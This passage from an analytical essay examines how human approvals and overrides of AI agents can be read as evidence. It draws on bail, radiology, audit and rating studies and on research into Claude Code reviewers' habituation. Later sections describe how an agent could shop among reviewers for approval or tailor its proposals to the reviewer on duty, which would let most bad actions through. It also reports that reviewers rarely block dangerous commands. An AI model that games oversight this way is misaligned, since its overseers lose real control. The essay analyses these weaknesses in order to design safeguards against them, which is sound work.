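Annotators agreed somewhat less on broader questions. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had stayed within its authority and safety limits, and agreed on 128 of 160 records. The three annotators in *AURA-Eval* (2026) were unanimous about the safety of 70 of 84 actions.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) has annotators score the risk of an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly 91.5% of the time and were within one point 91.7% of the time, so almost all disagreements were by two points or more. Usually one annotator saw a serious risk where the other saw little or none. This looks more like a difference in what they noticed or cared about than the difference in severity that the paper suggests neighbouring scores often reflect.

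Agreement is much lower on whether an agent may act without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) covers shopping agents. In the most favourable case, the product suited the user, was in stock at a normal price and could be returned. People let the agent buy it in 26 of 63 answers, wanted it to ask first in 33 and opposed the purchase in 4. Across all cases, α was only about 0.25. A person's other answers partly predicted what they would say, which suggests that the disagreement was systematic. The paper also notes that agreement stayed low as more people took part, but this is weak evidence, because α measures average agreement and there is no reason to expect it to rise with more raters.

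*It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) reports similar results for privacy. Its 169 participants decided which of nine versions of some information, from vague to detailed, an agent could share. Two people given the same scenario agreed on 59% of these decisions, while one person's decisions in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. So knowing who made a decision was at least as informative as knowing the scenario.

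These studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reviewers will agree more about whether an action broke a clear rule than about how much autonomy the agent should have. Approval records mix both questions, because a reviewer may refuse a good action to keep control of that kind of decision.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, study judgments that vary when they should be the same, such as different sentences for the same crime. They divide this variation into three parts, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with examples:

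- Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge gives harsher sentences than another.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters disagree about the price of a specific policy.
- Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

In an approval record, level noise is the difference in leniency between reviewers, and occasion noise consists of slips. Pattern noise may be the most informative part of the disagreement for an agent, which makes "noise" an unfortunate name for it.

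In a new invented example, reviewers A, B and C each see a random share of four kinds of action. The table shows how often they approve.

| Reviewer | Edit documentation | Delete old customer records | Copy records to a second server | Install an update | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
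| Average | 90% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 70% |

If the reviewers differed only in leniency, each would be the same distance from the average in every column. A and C would always be 10 points below it and B 20 points above. The variance due to leniency is the average of the squared distances:

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.020.

Subtracting these distances and the column averages leaves the pattern, shown here in percentage points.

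| Reviewer | Edit documentation | Delete old customer records | Copy records to a second server | Install an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| B | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| C | 0 | −20 | +10 | +10 |

The average of the 12 squared values is 0.013. The total disagreement variance is therefore 0.033, of which 60% is general leniency and 40% is specific to the type of action. (A little of B's pattern is an artefact. Leniency alone would have B approve 110% of documentation edits, so B can only fall short there.)

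The agent should correct for differences in its reviewers' leniency. If B starts handling 80% of the requests, with A and C handling 10% each, the pooled approval rate rises from 70% to 84%. Subtracting each reviewer's difference from the average approval rate brings it back to 70%. As with the Rasch model, this correction makes the agent's record comparable over time but doesn't show whether 70% is too strict or too lenient.

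The patterns need to be explained rather than corrected. A and C are equally strict overall, but A is more willing to let the agent delete customer records, and C is more willing to let it copy them. If C leaves, the average approval rate is 65% for deleting and 60% for copying. If A leaves, the rates are 50% and 75%. So which action is approved more often depends on who is reviewing.

The agent should first look for a missing feature, as the delivery robot did with its doors. Perhaps A knows that the second server is unencrypted and would approve copies to a safer one. If so, recording whether each server is encrypted would explain A's refusals, and the agent should use what A knows no matter who is on shift. If the agent finds no such fact, the reviewers may disagree about values, such as whether privacy matters more than keeping the data for analysis. More approvals can't settle that,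 so the agent should keep asking until someone with the authority sets a policy.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates disagreements over safety labels into mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differences in values. If the company's rules don't specify whether a copy counts as sharing, A and C may read them differently, in which case rewriting the rule would help.

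The agent should average out slips, but it can't tell from approval rates how many there are. Reviewer A, who approves half of all deletions, might approve the same sensible half every time or decide at random. The agent would have to repeat requests to find out which.

Small samples also create false patterns. If each percentage in the table came from ten verdicts, chance would add about 0.008 to the pattern variance on average, more than half as much as the real pattern contributes. With 100 verdicts each, chance would add less than 0.001. An agent that starts looking for hidden values after a few dozen requests will often be trying to explain patterns that arose by chance.

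*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that leniency explained less than in this example. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents for activities such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The other 70.3% includes individual patterns and measurement error, which the analysis couldn't separate. These are ratings rather than approvals, but they suggest that correcting for leniency would leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

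### The case for one correct label

Kahneman and colleagues have a good reason to call all of this noise. A defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free, and what happens to a customer's records shouldn't depend on who is reviewing the agent that day. Many of an agent's actions also have results that anyone can check, such as whether a test passes or a backup restores the data. A command that wipes the wrong database is a bad action even if two out of three reviewers approve it.

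The annotation studies partly support this view. Most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sentence pairs had one main answer, and some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved plain errors. *VariErr NLI* (2024) shows that annotators often recognise such errors when asked. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label, then judged whether their own and one another's labels and explanations made sense. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators rejected on reading their own explanations, and to 0.69 after the annotators had also checked each other's. Much, but not all, of the apparent variation was therefore error.

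Aroyo and Welty go too far in the other direction when they write that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". But they also report that the crowd was 81% accurate and the medical experts 79%, which makes sense only if some answers are better than others.

But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct either, because precise instructions can produce agreement by settling the contested question in advance. Aroyo and Welty describe guidelines that required annotators to record that a woman was located in the capital, even though the sentence said she had come somewhere else to get away from the capital. *LPS-Bench* excluded the six cases on which its annotators disagreed, and *AURA-Eval* dropped some cases because more than one label was defensible. *"Allow" to Achieve* states that its experts' agreement can't replace studying users who want different things.

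*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority votes silence minorities on questions such as toxicity, where no universal answer exists. Gordon and colleagues propose having someone openly choose whose judgments count. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to pick "juries" from the people their system had modelled. The moderators chose far more diverse groups than the dataset contained, which changed 14% of the system's decisions. A company could do the same for its agent, for example by giving the privacy team the final say on customer records. Each request would then have one correct verdict, but only because the company had chosen who decides, and the agent could not have learned that choice by counting approvals.

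Checking results is a better way to judge whether an agent got its facts right than whether it had permission to act. A refused action has no result to check, and a shopping agent may buy the right product at a good price and still annoy a user who wanted to be asked first.

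## Evidence from courts, hospitals and rating agencies

Judges, doctors and lenders, like an agent's reviewers, can't see what would have happened in the cases they refuse. Nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have turned up for court, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. But courts and hospitals often have two things that approval logs lack: nearly random assignment, because many cases go to whoever is on duty, and a record of what happened later in the cases that went ahead.

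### What random assignment and outcomes add

If courts assign defendants to judges at random, every judge sees about the same mix of cases, so differences in release rates show which judges are more lenient. Release rates don't show how well a judge chooses whom to release, because two judges who both release 70% of defendants may release very different people. Comparing their choices requires data on what the released defendants went on to do.

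The same reasoning applies to an agent. Suppose each of the three reviewers in the running example receives 1,000 randomly chosen actions, of which 800 are good, and the developer later learns how every approved action turned out.

| Reviewer | Approved, went well | Approved, went badly | Refused, result unknown | Success rate among approved | Possible task competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10 | 390 | 98% | 60–99% |
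| B | 784 | 160 | 56 | 83% | 78.4–84% |
| C | 776 | 194 | 30 | 80% | 77.6–80.6% |

In the last column, the lower figure assumes that every refused action was bad, and the upper figure assumes that every one was good.

Reviewer A refuses 200 good actions, which hides a lot of evidence of the agent's competence. A also hides nearly all of the agent's failures, while C lets the agent make 194 visible mistakes. An agent that worked only with A would find that 98% of its actions succeeded and might decide that it no longer needed a reviewer, even though it succeeds that often only because A stops the bad actions.

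Because all three reviewers saw the same mix of actions, the agent's task competence must lie within all three ranges, which means between 78.4% and 80.6%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that this overlap is the narrowest range the data can support without further assumptions. In general,

largest share approved and good ≤ p ≤ 1 − largest share approved and bad,

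where p is the agent's task competence and each "largest" is taken over the reviewers.

C couldn't help the developer decide between A and B without outcomes, but once outcomes are available, C is the most useful of the three for measuring the agent because it approves almost everything. Knowing that about 800 of every 1,000 actions are good, the developer can also calculate the reviewers' error rates. A approved 600 of about 800 good actions and 10 of about 200 bad ones, so its hit rate is about 75% and its false-alarm rate is about 5%.

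Chen and colleagues also give a formula that produces a single value instead of a range. With two reviewers, it is

p = (G₁ − G₂) / (R₁ − R₂),

where R is a reviewer's approval rate and G is the share of all requests that the reviewer approved and that went well. The formula is correct if, for instance, every reviewer favours good actions over bad ones by the same number of percentage points. In the example, the gap is 70 points for A, 18 for B and zero for C. The formula therefore puts the agent's task competence at 55% when applied to A and B, and at −31% when applied to B and C. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the trouble is that the reviewers differ in discernment.

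Chen and colleagues consider the formula's assumption too strong for many real cases. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, by simulating ten bank officers and hiding the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. A classifier trained on the ranges did better than one trained with the formula, even when the formula's assumption was true. They suggest this is because the formula divides by a quantity that is hard to estimate. The advantage over training only on approved loans grew as the officers relied more on information that wasn't in the record.

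### Using lenient judges to test a stricter policy

A lenient decider's outcomes can also show how a stricter policy would have worked. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call their method contraction. Suppose a developer has built an automatic screen that ranks actions by risk, and wants to know whether it is better than reviewer A:

1. Start with the 970 actions that C approved, since their results are known.
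2. Remove the 360 that the screen rates as riskiest. This leaves 610, the number that A approved.
3. Count how many of those 610 went badly.

If the screen lets through 25 bad actions per 1,000 and A lets through 10, A is better at the same level of strictness. The comparison is fair because A and C received the same mix of actions. Nobody has to guess how refused actions would have turned out, as long as the screen would also have refused the 30 that C refused. But contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient reviewer, and it is unreliable if that reviewer handled only a few cases.

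The same researchers also studied bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail if released, for example by missing a court date. Judges had released about half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. In a simulation, the algorithm could have reduced failures by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. The simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers also used the contraction approach, which avoids that estimate by starting from the most lenient judges. The algorithm again did better than the stricter judges.

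Later research on bail suggests that judges vary a great deal. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, about 90% did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

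An agent that learned from the average judge would conclude that human objections are mostly noise and could ignore the few judges worth listening to. It can identify those judges only if the record includes each judge's name and the outcomes.

### Radiologists who are cautious because they see less clearly

Judges in the bail studies may agree about who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) tested the same idea on radiologists in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. Their data covered about 4.7 million chest X-rays, read for signs of pneumonia by 3,199 radiologists in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration.

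X-rays there usually go to whichever radiologist is on call. Chan and colleagues compared patients who came to the same place at similar times, and checked whether 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders could predict who read the X-ray. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would get a diagnosis but only weakly predicted the radiologist. Because patients still differed somewhat between radiologists, the researchers repeated the main analysis at the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, and the main result was even stronger.

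In this study, outcomes are missing for the patients who were diagnosed with pneumonia, because they get antibiotics and it is then often impossible to tell whether they had it. A diagnosis is therefore like a reviewer's refusal, and a missed case is like a bad action the reviewer approved. The researchers counted a miss when an undiagnosed patient was found to have pneumonia within the next ten days.

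Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, sending more sick people home untreated. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, so the ones who diagnose the most must be worse at telling who is sick.

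The same logic can rank some reviewers without modeling how they think. Reviewer B refuses 26 more actions per 1,000 than C and lets through 34 fewer bad ones. Twenty-six extra refusals can stop at most 26 bad actions, so B must have better discernment than C. A refuses 334 more actions than B and lets through 150 fewer bad ones, which strictness alone could explain. A's higher d′ shows better discernment than B's only if one accepts the bell curves that the formula assumes.

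Chan and colleagues also fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy version of the patient's true condition and diagnoses pneumonia in everyone above a chosen cutoff. The correlation between what radiologists saw and the truth averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if missing a case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. At that ratio, it makes sense to diagnose anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 13%. Less skilled radiologists can confidently rule out pneumonia in fewer patients, so it makes sense for them to diagnose it more often. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

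A strict reviewer may be compensating for poor discernment. Correcting an agent's record for each reviewer's severity is still useful, but telling all reviewers to approve the same share of requests could do harm. Chan and colleagues found that making every radiologist diagnose at the same rate might leave patients worse off, while improving radiologists' accuracy could help much more. More skilled radiologists tended to spend longer on their reports and write shorter ones, which suggests that effort matters as well as talent.

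Ignoring differences in skill can also produce absurd results. If Chan and colleagues had assumed that radiologists differed only in caution, their data would have implied that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes people more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. The −31% in the agent example arises in the same way. Chan and colleagues point out a milder sign of the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail data, where the extra crime associated with more lenient judges was about the same as if those judges had picked the additional defendants to release at random.

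### When every expert refuses

Random assignment can't reveal the outcome of a case that every decider would refuse. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so even the most lenient judge's decisions can't show how such a defendant would behave if released. Likewise, if every reviewer refuses to let an agent change the payroll system, nobody learns whether it could have done so safely.

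*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why the usual statistical correction fails when reviewers never allow a certain kind of action. The correction weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of approval, so an approved action of a kind that reviewers allow 10% of the time counts as ten actions. A kind that reviewers never allow has no observed cases to weight, so a model trained on the other cases has to extrapolate and may be wrong.

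Their remedy is to learn from consistent refusals. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are all on record, and find the cases where the predicted chance of approval is below 5%. They use the experts' refusal as the true answer for those cases, and actual outcomes for the cases that went ahead.

They tried this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The data show whether a child was removed from home within two years, but only for referrals that the hotline's workers chose to investigate. The remedy made little difference to overall accuracy, because few of the decisions not to investigate were predictable enough to use. The researchers then altered the data so that the experts confidently and correctly ruled out many more cases. A model trained only on outcomes did badly on those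 cases, and the problem was visible only when the test included them. An agent that performs well on the kinds of action its reviewers approve may therefore perform badly on the kinds they always refuse.

Agreement is harder to measure when only one expert sees each case. If a single reviewer covers the night shift, for example, a model may treat that reviewer's habits as general agreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by calculating how each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more. Predictions that depend mainly on one or two experts are not treated as consensus.

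This protects against one person's bias, but not against a bias that everyone shares. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of decisions can't show whether experts agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake. Their method is fairly robust if a shared bias only makes refusal more likely for one group. If the bias leads experts to refuse almost every case of some kind, the method will learn to treat those refusals as correct. They suggest comparing decisions across groups to look for warning signs, but still rely on people who know the field to judge whether the consensus deserves trust.

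The risk is high when the reviewers are AI models, since even strong models from different companies made the same errors in Hossain and colleagues' tests. If the reviewers all wrongly approve an action, its results may eventually reveal the mistake, but an action they all wrongly refuse has no results. A developer could check unanimous refusals by letting the agent carry out a sample of the refused actions on a copy of the system, where mistakes do no damage.

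Outcomes can also fail to reflect risk. A child at risk may need only a visit from a social worker rather than removal from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a group of cases that hotline workers consistently treated as high-risk but that a model trained on removals tended to miss. Using the workers' agreement made the model considerably more precise for these cases. Similarly, a reviewer may be right to refuse an agent's action that passes every automatic check, for example because it exposes data that nobody has misused yet.

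### When the party under review picks the reviewer

Defendants usually can't choose their judge, and patients in an emergency department don't choose who reads their X-rays, but companies choose their auditors, the accountants who check their financial statements. Looking for an auditor who will give a favourable report is called opinion shopping.

Early evidence suggested that companies don't get cleaner audit reports by switching auditors. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a report that expressed reservations. But those that switched were no more likely to get a clean report the next year than those that stayed.

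Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that this was the wrong comparison. Suppose a struggling company has a 90% chance of a bad report from its current auditor and a 70% chance from a new one. If it switches, it will probably get another bad report, but it has still improved its chances. Lennox therefore used a statistical model to predict what report each company in a British sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching. The companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which suggests that they were shopping successfully. Some did so by keeping a lenient auditor. This evidence is weaker than a random assignment study because it also has the selective labels problem, since nobody sees the report that an auditor who wasn't hired would have given.

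Companies that issue bonds choose which agencies rate them. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors that average zero and the issuer publishes only the highest rating, that rating will on average be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the agencies' errors. The bias is larger for complicated assets because agencies disagree more about them.

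The evidence on ratings is mixed. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied complex bundles of debt that had received the top rating. It found that bundles rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one published rating, the opposite of what we would expect if issuers were simply hiding bad ratings, a form of shopping. It also found that agencies raised their ratings beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which it calls catering. For ordinary corporate bonds, *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) found little support for shopping. Companies seemed to seek a third rating mainly when it could decide whether a bond counted as investment grade, a status that many regulations depend on.

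If an agent could ask another reviewer after a refusal, it could shop for approval very effectively. In the running example, A alone approves 5% of bad actions. If the agent may ask A, B and C in turn and act on any approval, and their errors are independent, 99.4% of bad actions will get through. Adding a careful reviewer to such a system provides almost no protection. A refusal should therefore stand whichever reviewer the agent asks next, unless someone with the authority to reverse it does so.

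Even if the agent can't shop for a reviewer, it can change what it proposes when it knows who is on duty, whereas defendants rarely choose their crimes to suit a particular judge. Suppose the agent that gets 90% of routine edits and 60% of database changes right learns to propose only routine edits to B and only database changes to C. The outcomes will then imply that its task competence is at least 88% under B and at most 61% under C. Both can't be true of the same mix of actions, so ranges that don't overlap are a sign that the reviewers are no longer seeing comparable requests, although a smaller shift could go unnoticed.

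To keep the requests comparable, a company can record the agent's proposal before picking a reviewer at random, and not tell the agent who the reviewer is. This conflicts with the system that Mahmud and colleagues designed, which performs well because it uses information about who is on duty. A company could compromise by reserving a random share of requests for blind assignment and checking the results of those that go ahead. The agent could still learn what reviewers in general like to approve, but it couldn't tailor its proposals to individual reviewers in the reserved requests.

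## How people approve and interrupt deployed agents

Judges and radiologists get many of their cases more or less at random, and their records often include the outcomes. But people who supervise AI agents mostly supervise their own agent on work they chose, and the logs rarely show whether an approval was right. Researchers have still learned a good deal about when these people step in, what they approve and how closely they look before approving.

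### Why people take over

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks. On the shared tasks, people carried out 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on average.

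Some participants stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong thing or repeating the same useless action. Others had a preference they hadn't mentioned, for example for a brand of toothpaste, and stepped in when they saw the agent choosing something else. People also took over when a website was too awkward for the agent to use, or to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

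A log would record all of these as overrides, but they imply different things about the agent's competence at the task. A repeated useless click is the agent's fault. The toothpaste override mostly shows that the instructions were incomplete, and a precautionary override happens before the agent has made any mistake.

Developers also step in for reasons other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of the developers surveyed said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. An agent could therefore learn to avoid most overrides without becoming much safer.

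Guo and colleagues also measured how often and how late in the task each user stepped in, how many steps they took, and whether they gave control back. A clustering algorithm sorted the users into four styles.

| Style | When the user steps in | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent does almost everything |
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | The user tends to finish the task |
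| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | The user and the agent alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user soon hands control back |

The choice of four groups is arbitrary, because the algorithm produces as many as the researchers request, and with 20 people the groups average only five members. The differences between users matter more. Everyone used the same agent, but a developer counting overrides would think it flawless if they looked only at the hands-off group, which never overrode it, and much worse if they looked at the hands-on users.

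### Predicting the next override

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene. Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions caught | Predicted interventions that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85.3% | 0% | – |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% |
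| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 56.8% | 22.1% |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points. This is correct but makes the training look more effective than it was, because the untrained Gemma model predicted an intervention at nearly every step. After training, the model was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts one. It caught 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms, which would help a little but leave users to catch most problems themselves. It scored 0.303 on a 0-to-1 measure of timing, barely ahead of the 0.293 that Claude 4 Sonnet scored without special training. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

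The researchers also trained a separate version of a smaller model for each style except hands-off, which had no interventions to learn from. The hands-on and collaborative versions each worked best for their own group. But for takeover users, the hands-on version worked better than the takeover version, probably because the takeover group had intervened at only 11 steps. An agent whose reviewer rarely intervenes may therefore learn more from another reviewer who intervenes often.

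Finally, they built the predictions into a web agent that asked for help only when it expected the user to intervene. Users rated it 36.8% higher, on average, than people had rated the original agent. But only 16 people tried the new agent, four from the original group and 12 newcomers, and they did not randomly assign people to the two agents. The four who came back may also have been those who liked the original agent most.

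The questionnaire asked about things such as effort, control and speed, but not whether the agent had completed the tasks correctly. A model that predicts interventions learns when the user will step in. If a user never notices that the agent is ignoring a price limit, even a perfect model would predict no intervention, and the agent would continue.

### What Claude Code users approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic. Most people can understand a plan, and reviewing one is an obvious time to change direction. A permission prompt may show only a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which gives that example, examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval contributed to the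 harm in 80 of them, and approval prompts that didn't make the effects clear contributed in 31.

The 39% suggests that users read plans, and that an agent should treat the approval of a plan and the approval of a command as different kinds of evidence. It doesn't prove that users judge plans well, because they may reject a good one after changing their minds.

The 97% approval rate also covers only the requests that reach a user. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The rate therefore excludes any actions those users would have refused if Claude had asked.

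Most commands are probably safe, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people would notice a bad one, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which wouldn't run even if the tester approved it.

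Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This change goes in one direction, so the occasional slips that make one person's judgments vary don't fully explain it. It also means that reviewers' error rates don't stay constant, as they must if we are to estimate them without an answer key.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing human approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. But even if real users blocked three times as many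 dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve 59% of them.

### Habit, trust or hurry

Independent studies also suggest that people stop checking requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% approved requests by default. Interviewees mentioned familiar prompts, too many requests and tight deadlines. One said they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

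Most respondents (77%) said they checked more carefully when an agent's action involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals alone shouldn't count as evidence that a user wants the agent to make the same decision in future.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without looking closely. If these self-reports are accurate, approvals tend to be less informative for agents with more autonomy.

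*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did rather than what they said, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviewing period and 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The changes hadn't become smaller, and reviewers hadn't become more generous in general, since approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects.

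Yu and colleagues think habit explains the increase in approvals and drop in comments better than justified trust does, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. This argument isn't very convincing, since reviewers comment when they find problems, and better code would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they accept that they can't rule out a real improvement in the agents.

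A laboratory experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers know which code is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of the 71 defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

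Stronger programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest, so a company can't find its best reviewers by choosing those who use agents most. Asking reviewers how confident they are won't help much either. Review time may be more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but an approval after two seconds is still weaker evidence than one after two minutes.

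Participants were more alert just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a reviewer's discernment can change within an hour, and a stretch of good work by the agent may lower it.

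### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Approval is only one kind of signal, and people seem to rely on it less as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

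Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, and the extra interruptions are hard to explain if experienced users have stopped watching. But Anthropic also notes that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which would need more help anyway, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving every action. People who dislike the product may also never reach 750 sessions. Dissanayake and colleagues' study, which found no benefit from agent experience, suggests that interrupting more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more mistakes.

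In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so these interruptions were not really complaints. Claude itself classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

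As users gain experience, they interrupt an agent nearly twice as often, but they also use automatic approval more. The agent would conclude that it was getting worse if it treated every interruption as a correction, or better if it counted automatic approvals as a sign of competence. Either conclusion could be wrong, because the users may only have changed how they supervise.

Interruptions are easier to interpret alongside a separate measure of success. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone could have meant that staff were paying less attention. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so this evidence is weaker than checking the results directly.

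### What one approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much more likely a command is to be safe once a Claude Code user has approved it. The estimate assumes that 1% of commands are dangerous, an invented figure, and that users approve 97% of safe commands, the overall approval rate in real use. The share of dangerous commands that people block comes from the trial.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Chance of danger after approval | Chance of danger after refusal |
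|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.98% | 1.7% |

In the middle row, for example, the chance of danger after an approval is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089.

An approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.89%, and a refusal raises it to about 4.4%. After 50 prompts, an approval gives the agent almost no information. Across all testers, the implied discernment (d′) is about 0.8, worse than reviewer B's in the running example. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine two groups of people in two settings and assume that the approval rate for safe commands doesn't change during a session.

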